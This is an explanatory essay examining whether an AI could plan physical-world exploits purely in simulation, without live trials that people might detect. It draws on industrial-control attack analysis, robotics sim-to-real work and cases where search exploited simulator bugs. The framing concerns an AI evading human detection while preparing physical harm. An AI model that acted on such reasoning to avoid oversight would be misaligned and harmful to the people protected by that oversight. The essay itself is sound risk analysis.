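# Can AI find physical-world exploits through simulation alone, without live trials?

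## The claim and the terms it depends on

A computer simulation is a program that calculates how part of the world would behave, so people can experiment without touching the real thing. Engineers use simulations to design aircraft, tune heating systems and train robots. In some accounts of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI), an AI system uses simulation to work out, entirely in software, how to make a physical system behave harmfully, and the plan succeeds the first time anyone carries it out.

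A *physical-world exploit* is a way to make a physical system behave harmfully by using a weakness in its design or control. A *live trial* is an attempt on the real target, or on real equipment of the same kind, whose outcome the planner sees. *Simulation alone* means searching and testing entirely in software, with no new measurements of the physical system during the work.

### Three forms of the claim

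The strong form of the claim is that a plan found entirely in software works on the first real attempt. Thane Ruthenis defends something close to this in the LessWrong essay *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*, arguing against the view that an AI would first need long experiments, which people could notice and stop.

A more modest form of the claim is that simulation narrows a huge number of possible plans to a few promising candidates, and live trials then show which of them work, if any. The most modest form is only that simulation cuts the number of trials, which engineers take for granted. *Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification (VVUQ)*, an overview from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, lists fewer physical tests among the benefits of computational modelling. Even a commenter on Ruthenis's essay who calls zero experiments impossible grants that a very capable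 AI would need fewer than people do.

Reducing live trials from a thousand to ten saves an attacker money, but eliminating them also removes the last chances to catch a trial in progress. *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015), a paper for the security training body SANS, describes how attacks develop on *operational technology* (OT), the computers and networks that run physical processes such as pumps, valves and breakers. According to the paper, an attacker who wants a reliable effect must test on similar or identically configured systems. Testing takes time, so an attacker may break into a network long before doing any harm. It may also require real equipment, and buying that equipment makes the attacker easier to detect because governments can watch for unusual purchases.

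Even so, defenders have little chance of being warned. Assante and Lee add that attackers usually develop their methods on stolen data, where defenders can't see them, and that few defenders can see who is buying industrial hardware. Assante and Lee were writing from professional experience about human attackers, and the strong form of the claim contradicts their rule that testing is unavoidable.

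### Copying a program and modelling a room

A household thermostat illustrates the difficulty. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating and cooling control, gives the rule that the simplest kind follows. With a target of 20 °C and a gap of one degree, the thermostat switches the heating on when the room is at 19 °C or below, switches it off at 20 °C or above, and leaves it as it is in between.

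Anyone who has the thermostat's program can copy it exactly, and the copy gives the same commands for the same temperature readings. *Emulation*, which means running the real software on imitated hardware, relies on this to copy the program's logic instead of approximating it.

Nobody can copy the room that way, because its walls, air and radiators are physical. Software can only approximate them with a model, a set of equations and numbers that represent them. The room keeps warming after the thermostat switches off, for instance, because the radiators still hold hot water. The review's illustrative model describes the whole room with three numbers. Heating left on indefinitely would raise the temperature by K = 20 degrees. The room completes about two thirds of any such change in τ = 90 minutes. Each command takes effect after a delay of θ = 3 minutes.

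With these numbers, the temperature swings by more than the one-degree gap in the program. The room's warming rate with the heating on and its cooling rate with the heating off add up to K/τ, about 0.22 degrees a minute. Because each command takes effect three minutes late, the overshoot at the top and the undershoot at the bottom add up to Kθ/τ, about 0.67 degrees. The full swing is therefore roughly 1.7 degrees, which matches the review's simulation. If the delay in the real room is six minutes instead, the swing grows to about 2.3 degrees, even though the copy of the program is still perfect, and studying the program would not reveal the mistake.

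How much such a mistake matters depends on what the model is for. *Fidelity* is how closely a simulator matches the real system in the quantities that matter for a stated purpose, and a simulator can be more accurate for one quantity than for another. *Real-world and simulated thermal data from 960 residential multi-zone buildings* (2026) compares a simulation with measurements from two test houses over 15 days in March. Simulated heat use ended up 8.5% off in one house and 6.9% off in the other, but the error was only 0.4% for the heat that the second house drew from its solar collectors. An error of 6.9% may be fine for a fuel budget, but it doesn't show that the simulator can predict the minute when a particular bedroom will reach 20 °C.

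The *reality gap* is the difference between how something performs in simulation and how it performs in the world. In their survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) call that difference the performance gap and use "reality gap" for the underlying mismatch between simulator and world. In their view, no simulator is perfect, but none has to be if the controller can cope with the differences. The thermostat can cope because it reads the actual temperature and reacts. A wrong delay in the model adds about two thirds of a degree of swing, but the room still stays near 20 °C. A timer that runs the heating for a fixed forty minutes has no thermometer, so it cannot correct for errors in the model of the room.

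### The four premises

The strong form needs four things to be true of the same target:

1. The planner can build a good enough simulator from information already available.
2. Searching that simulator turns up a harmful plan.
3. The plan works outside the simulator.
4. The planner has grounds to know this without trying the plan.

In a harmless version of the problem, a caretaker wants a room to be at 20 °C by eight o'clock on the first cold morning of the year. The caretaker has never run the heating and has to work out from a desk when to switch it on.

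Some of the information needed to build a simulator is easy to get. *The Smart Buildings Control Suite* (Goldfeder, Dean and colleagues, 2024) describes how one technician turned the floor plans of a two-storey office building into a working simulator in under three hours. The plans did not show how fast heat moves through the walls and out of the building, so the team found those values by *calibration*, which means setting a simulator's parameters from measurements of the real system. Over a one-day test, calibration reduced the simulator's average error from 1.62 °C to 0.56 °C. An attacker would need comparable measurements of the target system, which its owner would not want to share.

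The caretaker can quickly run the model with every possible switch-on time and see which ones give 20 °C by eight. An attacker has far more combinations to search, with no guarantee that any of them does harm. A search can also find only what the simulator contains, so if the caretaker's model has no windows, no search will show that opening one cools the room.

Suppose the search succeeds, and the caretaker saves fuel by picking the latest switch-on time that still reaches 20 °C in the model. Of all the times that passed, this one is the most likely to fail in reality if the model is slightly wrong. A closely related problem is the *optimizer's curse*, in which the option that scores best on a noisy estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated.

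The room may be warm at eight by luck. To have good reason to expect it, we need *validation*, which means checking a simulator's predictions against real measurements that were not used to build it. ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025) distinguishes the conditions in which people have checked a model from those in which they intend to use it. If the intended use falls outside the checked conditions, the prediction is an extrapolation. Goldfeder and colleagues calibrated their simulator on data from two days in July 2023 and validated it on data from the following day. The 0.56 °C error they found is good evidence of the simulator's accuracy for another July day in that building, but poor evidence of its accuracy for a January morning.

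An attacker who can tolerate failure might try a plan without any such grounds. But if the attacker sees the outcome of a failed attempt, that attempt is a live trial, and a second attempt that uses what the attacker learned no longer fits the strong form. The much weaker claim that simulation yields candidates requires only a simulator and a search good enough that some of the plans succeed in live trials, and nobody has to know in advance which ones.

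### The ladder from theory to the live target

Between a calculation on paper and the real room lie several kinds of test, each with more of the real thing in it.

| Test | The thermostat | The room | Simulation alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure theory | Its rule, as an equation | Equations with textbook values | Yes |
| Calibrated simulator | Its rule, rewritten in the simulator | Equations fitted to measurements | Yes, if the measurements are old |
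| Emulation | Its real program on an imitated chip | A model | Yes, if the model's measurements are old |
| Hardware in the loop | A real device | A model that feeds it imitated temperatures | No |
| Physical replica | A real device | A second room, built like the first | No |
| Live target | The device on the wall | The room itself | No |

A *hardware-in-the-loop* test connects a real device to a simulated physical process. This is no longer simulation alone, because the tester learns something from a physical object. In the thermostat example, the test amounts to a live trial on equipment of the same kind, but the room remains untested until somebody builds a replica of it or turns on the heating.

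In industry, a *programmable logic controller* (PLC), a small computer that reads sensors and drives equipment, does the thermostat's job. Laboratories that study such systems use several rungs of the ladder together. NIST, the US standards institute, requires its testbed for networked physical systems to support pure simulation, emulated hardware and hardware in the loop. *High-Fidelity Testbed* (2025), from the US national laboratory PNNL, describes a power-grid installation that couples real-time simulators with industrial equipment. A *cyber range*, an isolated network that imitates a real one for practice or testing, may hold emulated machines, real ones or both. A success on a cyber range therefore counts as simulation alone only if everything in the range was software.

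Laboratories still use less realistic tests because the more realistic ones are slow. The textbook chapter *Cyber Model‐Based Evaluation Background* describes the usual choice as a trade between the realism of a live experiment and the speed of a simulation. If a test room takes an hour and a half to warm up, a search that needs a million tries is practical only in a simulator.

Emulation can also miss physical behaviour such as timing. A program's logic is the same on an emulated chip, but a real controller often has a slow processor and may respond late. *Validating an emulation-based cybersecurity model with a physical testbed* (Huang, Wlazlo and colleagues, 2023) reports the same network experiment on a fully virtual testbed and on one with real industrial controllers and protective relays. A statistical comparison showed that the emulation was close enough to the hardware. This is real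 but narrow support for emulation, because the experiment concerned network behaviour and did not use the devices' control logic. The team knew of no earlier study that had checked emulated devices of this kind against physical ones.

### Whether old measurements count

A strict reader could object that a calibrated simulator is not simulation alone, since it contains real measurements. Hardly anything would then qualify, because even the textbook figure for how well brick conducts heat comes from measurement, and the strong form of the claim would be false by definition. A lenient reader could accept any work whose last step took place in software, but then a team could run hundreds of real tests, feed the results into its simulator, and still credit simulation with the success.

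Under the definition of simulation alone, a planner may use measurements that existed before the work began, including to calibrate a simulator, but may not take new ones during the work. Success therefore depends heavily on what information the planner had to start with. A caretaker with last winter's temperature log for this very room may well get the switch-on time right at the first attempt. One who has only the floor plans is in the position of the uncalibrated office simulator, whose average error was nearly three times that of the calibrated one. Both could report that they "used only simulation", but the first caretaker's success is no evidence that the second would succeed. The same applies to attackers. A result from a calibrated simulator supports the strong form of the claim only for planners who could have obtained the same measurements.

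Roboticists speak of *zero-shot transfer* when they train something in simulation and use it in the real world with no further training on real data. That can be simulation alone, but the general recipe that Aljalbout and colleagues give ends with testing the robot in the real world, adjusting the simulator to fit the results, and training again. The last controller may therefore transfer zero-shot after several earlier ones have failed in live trials.

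A *digital twin* raises the same problem continually. It is a model of one particular physical system that its operators keep up to date with data from that system. *Security and Trust Considerations for Digital Twin Technology* (Voas, Mell and colleagues, 2025) found no agreed definition of the term, but it treats monitoring a real object as fundamentally different from simulating one. The National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) makes the two-way exchange between object and model central to its definition. While the data keep arriving, anyone who works on the twin is using new measurements of the real system.

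A copy of the twin that is cut off from its data is an ordinary calibrated simulator again, and it gradually goes out of date. If sludge collects in the radiators or somebody pushes a bookcase in front of one, the copy still models the room as it was before. The National Academies call for continual validation partly because the physical object changes. Even so, such a copy could be very useful to an attacker, since Voas and colleagues warn that whoever compromises a twin gets all the data about the object behind it. Those data, current up to the day of the theft, could supply much of what a good enough simulator needs.

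## How simulators go wrong and what searching them does to the errors

The caretaker's model of the room can be wrong in at least five ways. A careful person could find some of these errors from a desk, but would have to measure the room to find the others.

### Five kinds of error

*Missing physics* means the simulator leaves out something that affects the real system, like the windows in the caretaker's model. Aljalbout and colleagues list many more cases from robotics. Most robot simulators treat limbs as perfectly rigid, although real ones bend and vibrate under load. Few include the battery, so a simulated motor always has full power, while a real one weakens as the voltage drops. Touch is especially difficult to simulate because real materials deform under pressure and their friction changes with speed. Simulators often reduce a contact to a few points to save computing time, so a simulated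 hand may hold a cup that the real hand drops.

*Wrong parameters* are wrong numbers in the right equations, such as a delay of three minutes in the model when the real delay is six. Calibration corrects many of them, but some properties are hard to measure and others change over time.

*Numerical approximation* introduces error because a real room cools continuously, but a program calculates its temperature in steps. The simplest procedure, Euler's method, assumes that the room keeps cooling at the same rate until the next step. If a room with τ = 90 minutes is 20 degrees warmer than it would be without heating, and the heating is switched off, the exact solution leaves it 7.4 degrees warmer after 90 minutes. Euler's method gives 5.9 degrees with half-hour steps, 6.9 with ten-minute steps and 7.3 with one-minute steps.

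*Unknown starting conditions* matter even if the simulator is perfect. Somebody still has to enter how warm the room and the water in the radiators are at midnight.

*People and maintenance* are the hardest to specify in a simulator. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, simulators usually represent people as simple figures with preset movements and basic reactions, and often leave out wear and changes in temperature. The caretaker's model omits the teacher who opens a window at seven and the valve that a plumber replaced in August without updating the drawings. An outsider working from those drawings cannot discover the new valve.

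### Verification and validation

*Verification* means checking that a program solves its equations correctly. The caretaker can halve the time step and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the step was too long. This requires no temperature measurements, so an AI system could do it alone, and probably more thoroughly than people do.

Validation, by contrast, needs measurements, which extra computing cannot replace. An attacker with a stolen log could calibrate a simulator on half of it and validate on the other half without a live trial, but the check would cover only the conditions in the log.

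A model's *validation domain* is the set of conditions in which people have checked it, which for most physical systems means normal operation. Harmful plans are usually meant to create conditions that a system's owners work hard to avoid, so those conditions are rarely recorded outside accident reports and manufacturers' tests. Even specialists' models can fail outside normal operation. For example, one power-grid model did not reproduce a real blackout.

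A simulator can leave out a great deal and still serve its purpose. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) describe a simulator of a small wheeled robot that steers by infrared and light sensors. They modelled the distance from each sensor to the nearest object but ignored the object's height. They based this choice partly on intuition and partly on early experiments. This model was enough for a robot that only has to avoid walls, but would not be enough for one that has to climb over them.

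An attacker could likewise manage with an imperfect simulator, but it would have to be accurate about how the target fails, and most simulators are built to predict how things work.

### Errors that grow and errors that fade

In some systems, a tiny error in the starting conditions grows until the prediction is worthless. Mathematicians call such systems *chaotic*. While the error is small, it grows roughly as

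d(t) = d₀ · exp(λt),

where d₀ is the error at the start, t is the time since then, and λ is the rate of growth. The prediction remains useful until the error reaches the largest size that the planner can tolerate, D. That happens at

t = (1/λ) · ln(D/d₀).

Because of the logarithm, better measurements extend the prediction only slightly. Making d₀ a thousand times smaller adds ln(1000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ. Suppose λ is 0.5 per day and the planner can tolerate an error of 1 unit. A starting error of 0.1 reaches that size after 4.6 days. If the planner measures the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely, the prediction lasts 18.4 days, just under two weeks longer. Another thousandfold improvement would add the same amount of time.

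This limit applies even with the exact equations and unlimited computing power. Aljalbout and colleagues give air turbulence and complex fluid flow as examples. New measurements along the way would reset the error, but planners who work by simulation alone don't have them.

Planning by simulation can still work in chaotic systems. A plan that takes an hour may finish long before the errors matter. Averages can also stay predictable when details do not, so a planner who needs a windy week rather than a gust at a particular minute may succeed.

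Many engineered systems instead damp errors out. If the caretaker's guess about the temperature at midnight is wrong by 2 degrees, the error shrinks as d₀ · exp(−t/τ). After three hours it is 0.27 degrees, and by morning it is almost gone. Such systems are much better suited to simulation because the planner hardly needs to know their starting conditions.

Errors from wrong parameters, by contrast, persist. If continuous heating raises the room's temperature by 18 degrees and the model has K = 20, the prediction ends up 2 degrees too high and stays there. The damping may also hold only within limits. Engineers design plants to return to normal after small disturbances, which makes them predictable near normal operation. A plan meant to do damage has to push the system beyond the point where it recovers, and the planner can no longer count on errors dying away there.

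### Small errors in long plans

The longer a plan is, the more chances the simulator has to be wrong. Suppose that at each step there is a 1% chance that the real system departs from the simulator's prediction. The chance of at least one departure is then about 10% for a ten-step plan, 63% for 100 steps, and 95% for 300 steps.

The *simulation lemma* turns this into a mathematical guarantee. It comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. Given a model's largest error in any single step, the lemma limits how far the model's prediction of a plan's total reward can be off. In the version that *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents, the limit grows with the square of the plan's effective length (roughly, how many steps ahead still count), because one early error can throw off every later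 step. The limit for a plan ten times as long is therefore a hundred times larger. Since the longer plan could also earn ten times as much reward, the limit as a share of the possible reward is ten times larger. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that growth in proportion to length is the best achievable in general.

These are worst-case bounds, and *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) shows that the older ones overestimate how errors compound. Adding up a 1% chance of error per step gives a 200-step plan a 200% chance of going wrong, which is meaningless. Multiplying the 99% chances of staying on the predicted path gives about a 13% chance of staying on it for all 200 steps, so the chance of leaving it is 87%. Many departures are also harmless, as when a room warms a minute later than predicted.

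The guarantee requires the model's error to be small at every step of the plan, even steps unlike anything in the data, and this weakness matters more for exploits. A second version of the lemma in the 2022 survey separates the model's error on the data used to build it from the error that arises when the plan departs from the behaviour that produced those data. A model built from a plant's ordinary records may be very accurate on those records, but a plan to damage the plant departs far from ordinary operation. *A Note on Loss Functions* adds that models learned from images can generate configurations that are impossible for the real system, and that errors then often accumulate badly.

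Practitioners respond by keeping simulated plans short. The survey mentions work that looks fewer than ten steps ahead in a learned model. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a controller that plans a short way ahead and replans at every step from the latest observation. Its predicted rewards were close to the actual ones on a task of swinging up a two-jointed pendulum. According to the paper, the short plans and frequent replanning probably explain this.

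An attack that worked like this could still fit the strong form of the claim, because the corrections would happen during the first real attempt, not in an earlier trial. But the attacker would need live readings from the target and time to react to them. An attacker who had to fix the whole sequence in advance couldn't make these corrections.

### The optimizer's curse

The errors described so far occur even when the planner doesn't search for a good plan. Searching makes them worse, because a plan can rank first either by being good or by benefiting from the simulator's mistakes. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that a decision maker who always picks the option with the highest estimate should expect the result to fall short of that estimate, even if each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high.

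The winner's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, and the winner's true value is no higher than the best option's true value. Subtracting true value from estimate therefore gives at least as large a difference for the winner as for the best option. That difference averages zero for the best option, so it must average zero or more for the winner.

If all the options are equally good and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the option with the highest estimate will still look better than it is. The average overestimate is 0.85 units with three options, 1.54 with ten, about 3.2 with a thousand and about 4.9 with a million. The growth slows down, but a million options is a small search for a computer.

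Equally good options are the worst case, because their estimates differ only because of error. If three options have true values one unit apart, the winner is overestimated by 0.54 units and is the right choice 73% of the time. If they are three units apart, the overestimate is 0.07 units and the winner is the right choice 98% of the time. The 2006 paper printed 0.22 instead of 0.54. Smith and Winkler (2007) explained in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* that the simulation behind that set of figures contained an error. Most of the wrong figures understated the curse.

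The optimizer's curse is weaker when all options share the same errors. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces an example from the original paper with two equally good options, each of which may look better or worse than it is by a fixed amount. The winner has a 75% chance of looking too good if the errors are independent, but a 50% chance if they are identical, in which case the winner's estimate is right on average. Many simulator errors are partly shared. A wrong K shifts the caretaker's prediction for every switch-on time, so a million similar plans suffer less from the curse than a million unrelated ones. The shared error still affects every plan's prediction of what will happen in the real room.

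When the options really do differ, part of the winner's lead is genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use a standard formula for that part. If the true values have a standard deviation of s and the errors have a standard deviation of e, then the genuine share of the lead is

s² / (s² + e²).

Half of the lead is error when the errors are spread as widely as the true values, and 90% is error when they are spread three times as widely.

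In a search through a thousand plans with both spreads equal to 1, the top-scoring plan scores about 4.6 units above the average plan but is really about 2.3 units above it. That is still far better than a plan picked at random. But if a plan has to be at least 3 units above average to do anything at all, the top-scoring plan has only about a one in six chance of working, even though its simulated score is well above the threshold. Live trials of several of the top plans would probably turn up one that works, but a single attempt would probably fail.

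Hu and Tang measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scores better on a set of test questions. With 16 questions, only 1% to 51% of the winning version's lead over the other new versions was genuine, depending on the setting. In a later preregistered study, after repeated rounds of selection on the same 16 questions, the final scores were 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the models' accuracy on new questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

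Those errors came mostly from chance in a small sample, and asking more questions reduced them. Simulator errors often don't shrink that way. If a model has a wall wrong, it gives the same wrong answer every time, and a longer search only finds more plans that benefit from that error.

### Searches that exploited their simulators

*RENEW* (2026) defines *model exploitation*, a term from reinforcement learning, as optimizing within an imperfect learned model and finding errors that produce high rewards in the model but not in the real environment. Hand-written simulators have the same problem, because a search program keeps whatever scores highest, whether the score comes from a good design or from a bug.

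Jakobi and colleagues studied it in a small experiment using *artificial evolution*. In this method, a program makes altered copies of many candidate controllers, scores them, and breeds from the best. The controllers had to steer a simulated robot around obstacles or towards a lamp. For each task, the team ran the search five times at each of three levels of random noise in the simulated sensors and motors: none, the amount they had measured on the real robot, and double that amount. They then loaded the 30 controllers onto the real robot and rated out of ten how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

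| Noise in the simulator | Obstacle avoidance | Light seeking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

One controller from the noiseless simulator circled the arena by turning exactly ninety degrees each time. The real robot never turned exactly ninety degrees, so it drifted off course and hit things on the side where its controller ignored the sensors. Too much simulated noise also caused failures. One light-seeking controller moved forward only when noise raised both sensor readings at once. On the real robot, which had less noise, it jittered from side to side and was useless.

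The scores are the researchers' own impressions, and the robot they chose was unusually easy to simulate. Search exploited the simulator's noise level both when it was too low and when it was too high, but every controller behaved at least somewhat similarly in simulation and reality, and some behaved almost identically. The good results came from a simulator the team had calibrated with extensive measurements of the robot.

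*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand stories from researchers who use artificial evolution. Several involve the kinds of error described above. In one project, simulated swimmers twitched small body parts so fast that errors in Euler's method built up and pushed them through the water at impossible speeds. In another, the simulator used longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Evolution produced creatures of only a few cells, which sank into the ground between steps and got a free push when the program forced them out.

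A third search was meant to find a gentle way to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. It found a braking force too large for the computer to store. The number rolled over to zero, and the program scored the landing as perfectly soft.

Searching can expose errors even in an established model. Physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms, and a search for low-energy arrangements put all the atoms in the same place. The physicists fixed the model, but the next search's result violated a different physical law, and they gave up the collaboration. The model had presumably worked well for the arrangements that physicists normally study, but the searches went outside that range twice in one project.

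Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so we can't use the collection to estimate how often searches go wrong. It may also overrepresent errors that are easy to spot. A result that puts atoms on top of one another is obviously wrong, but a plan that depended on a friction value 10% too low would look sensible until it failed.

More recent methods behave the same way. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that were trained to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator and learned to ride on top of boxes and push ramps out through the walls. It also describes a controller that learned to play the video game Doom entirely inside a neural network trained to imitate the game. In some runs, the controller moved in a way that kept the simulated monsters from firing and put out fireballs that had started to form, which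 doesn't work in the real game.

The same problem arose in *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, in which Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) used a language model to search for three-dimensional arrangements of solar panels that catch more sunlight than a flat one. The model repeatedly rewrote a program that generates such arrangements, and a simulator calculated how much energy each would collect in Boston on a single June day. The first winning designs were about four times as efficient as a flat panel, but some of their panels had nothing holding them up.

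After the team changed the scoring to rule that out, the search produced stacks of tiny slivers with gaps of less than a millimetre. The simulator did not detect such small obstacles, so the same light passed through solid panels and was counted several times. Further fixes removed this exploit too. Among designs with the same panel area as an earlier human design, the best then collected 2.9% more energy than the human one. This figure also comes from the simulator, which ignores scattered daylight and electrical losses between mismatched panels, either of which could have an effect larger than 2.9%.

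The solar case also gives some support to the strong form of the claim. An AI coding agent, supervised by a human expert, identified the floating panels and suggested the fix without anyone having to build anything. AI systems now have plenty of general knowledge about the world, which is enough to catch absurd results.

General knowledge is less useful for correcting a wrong prediction than for spotting one. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) describes a humanoid robot controller trained in a neural-network simulator to lift a box. When the hand moved into a lifting pose, the simulated box jumped into its grasp. The error was obvious, but to correct the simulator the researchers used live trials, running the faulty controller on the real robot and recording what happened.

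Search can exploit a flawed checker even in pure mathematics. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for mathematical constructions, sometimes exploited a checker that tested a condition only at separate points instead of everywhere. Mathematicians can settle such cases with a proof, but a result about a physical system ultimately has to be checked by measurement.

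Simulators can also omit real weaknesses. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment by Bird and Layzell (2002), who ran artificial evolution on real electronic circuits to find one that produced a steady signal of 25,000 cycles a second. One of the successful circuits was a radio receiver that used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified signals from nearby computers. Ordinary circuit simulators do not model nearby computers, so a search in software could not have found this solution.

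### Ensembles, penalties and margins

One defence against these problems is to build an *ensemble*, a group of models that differ in their parameters or training, and distrust any plan for which the models' predictions disagree. The caretaker could make ten room models with different values of K and θ and keep only switch-on times that work in all ten. A planner can also lower a plan's score in proportion to the disagreement. *Dream-MPC* mentions ensembles as a way to reduce model exploitation further.

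Adding noise to the simulator serves a similar purpose. Jakobi and colleagues discuss the idea that a controller that works with more noise than the real world contains will also work despite the simulator's other faults. They found some support for this but called it inconclusive. Roboticists have since extended the idea to randomizing the simulator's physical parameters, a method called domain randomization.

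Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse is to move every score towards what the planner expected beforehand. In the example with equal spreads, a score of 4.6 units above average becomes 2.3, and on average the disappointment disappears. This works only if the planner knows how large the errors are compared with the real differences, and Ben-Haim questions where those numbers would come from. For a simulator, they usually come from validation, so the planner again needs measurements.

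Hu and Tang had an easier problem, because they could estimate the size of the errors from the test results. With 16 questions, the winners' measured advantage was about 5 points too high on average, and Hu and Tang's correction brought it within 0.6 points of the true value. But the stricter rules they tried for accepting new versions did no better over whole runs than keeping whatever scored best.

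Ben-Haim's preferred answer is to choose for robustness. Instead of asking which plan scores highest, the planner asks which plan could tolerate the largest error and still be good enough. For a single option, this is

(predicted result − required result) / size of a typical error.

Suppose the unheated room is at 5 °C. With K = 20, τ = 90 minutes and θ = 3 minutes, the model gives 5:52 as the latest switch-on time that reaches 20 °C by eight. This plan has zero robustness because the predicted temperature equals the required one. If the true K is 18, the room will reach only 18.5 °C by eight. Switching on at midnight and leaving the heating on gives a predicted 24.9 °C. That plan wastes fuel but still works if K is as low as about 15.

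A planner with only one attempt probably has the best chance with a plan that has a wide margin for error. Such a plan doesn't need a precise simulator, but it has to exist and the planner has to have the resources to carry it out. An attacker may not find one, because engineers build safety margins into their systems to keep them from failing.

These defences only work against errors that somebody has thought of. If ten room models with ten values of K all leave out the windows, they will agree perfectly on a room without windows, and the penalty for disagreement will be zero. The typical error in Ben-Haim's formula will also be too small, because it covers only the uncertainties on the caretaker's list. A midnight start protects against a slow radiator, a low K and a colder night than expected, but not against a boiler that broke down in the summer, a possibility the caretaker's model leaves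 out.

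## Robots trained in simulation and run in the world

The third premise of the strong form is that a plan found in a simulator works outside it. Only a real-world test can show whether a plan does, however carefully the planner guards against the simulator's errors. Roboticists have been comparing simulated and real results since the 1990s, so their field has the longest public record on this premise.

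Roboticists usually use the simulator to produce a *policy*, a program that turns sensor readings into motor commands many times a second. Most policies are now neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. The simulated robot starts by moving almost at random, the simulator scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the network to make high-scoring commands more likely. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes how Swift, a small racing drone, learned to fly through a course of square gates. The simulated drone earned points for approaching the next gate, keeping it in view and flying smoothly, and lost points for crashing. Training ran 100 simulated drones at once, and the initial 100 million steps took 50 minutes on one workstation.

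### Narrowing the reality gap

Roboticists call calibration *system identification*. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes a five-fingered robot hand at the AI company OpenAI. When the team sent the same commands to the real hand and its simulated copy, the joints moved differently. The lower part of a real finger bent before the tip, as in a human hand, but both parts of a simulated finger bent together. The team added a tendon and pulleys to the simulated fingers, then adjusted the parameters until the two hands' movements matched as closely as possible.

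Recordings don't always determine what a simulator's parameters should be. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of a robot pushing a block that is harder to move across a table than the simulator predicted. The block may be heavier than modeled, or the friction may be higher, or both may be true. Either correction makes the simulated push match the real one, but the two corrected simulators predict different forces for lifting the block. An attacker who has only records of normal operation can face the same problem.

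*Domain randomization* means training a policy in many versions of the simulator, each with different parameters, so that it can't depend on any one version. By the end of training, OpenAI's simulated hand was being trained with cubes between 49 and 66 millimetres wide and with gravity between 6 and 14 m/s² (on Earth it is about 9.8). The researchers hoped that a policy that worked in all these versions would also work in the real world. The training program started from parameters measured on the real hand and widened each range whenever the policy was doing well, a method that Akkaya and colleagues call automatic domain randomization.

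The same team also trained a network to judge the cube's orientation from camera images. Without randomization, its error was 4° on simulated images and 129° on real ones, which is about as bad as guessing at random. With randomization, its error rose to 6.5° on simulated images but fell to 7.8° on real ones.

If the simulator's equations are wrong, tuning its parameters will not fix them. Roboticists can then train a *residual model* on recordings of the real robot to predict and correct the simulator's errors. They can also train an actuator model on recorded motor commands and responses. Most simulators assume that a motor delivers the requested force immediately, but real motors lag, and their gears have slack. Manufacturers also build filters and limits into a motor's controller, often without giving buyers access to them. A learned actuator model can reproduce these effects even if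 nobody knows their cause.

Finally, a team can train the policy itself on a mixture of simulated and real experience. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a method that uses a limited amount of real data and gives less weight to simulated situations where the simulator's behavior doesn't match that data.

These methods differ in how much real-world data they require from a planner who works only in simulation. Domain randomization needs only plausible parameter ranges, and system identification can use old measurements if they exist. Residual models and mixed training need recordings of the real robot in situations much like the task. For an attacker, those situations are the conditions in which the target fails, which are rarely recorded.

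### Walking robots

Zero-shot transfer is now routine for robots with legs. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues, 2026) calls it the dominant way to put learned controllers on hardware. Three of the paper's four authors work at Apptronik, which makes the humanoid robot Apollo. They report that policies trained in their main simulator of Apollo walk reliably on the real robot without further training. They give no success counts, but Aljalbout and colleagues also list two-legged and four-legged walking, including over difficult terrain, among the main successes of simulation.

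Teams use real-world data before training begins. According to Morgenstein and colleagues, a team has to experiment extensively to find the inertia of the motors' rotors, the friction in the joints, the delay between command and movement, and how weight is distributed through the body. Small differences in the model can greatly affect transfer. After each deployment, the team compares the real robot's movements with the simulated ones and refines the model again, so the latest zero-shot policy depends on earlier runs on the same machine.

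### Swift

Using only its own sensors and computer, Swift raced against three human champions on a 75-metre course designed by a professional pilot. It won 15 of 25 races, including most of its races against each champion, and set the fastest time. It lost four races after colliding with the opponent, four after colliding with a gate, and two because it was slower.

Kaufmann and colleagues trained the policy in a simulator that relied heavily on data from the real drone. They fitted the simulated aerodynamics to flights on the race course, using motion-capture cameras to measure the drone's movements. They modeled the motor controller and the battery from logs of the drone's electronics, and the simulated controller predicted the commands to each motor with an error below 1%. They flew a first version of the policy around the real course three times, for about 50 seconds in total. From those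 flights they built residual models of the drone's motion and of the errors in its estimate of its own position, and continued the training in the corrected simulator.

Those three flights were live trials, so Swift did not rely on simulation alone. The comparison with the human pilots was reasonable because they also had a week to practise on the course, but a planner who has never seen the course would not have had that practice.

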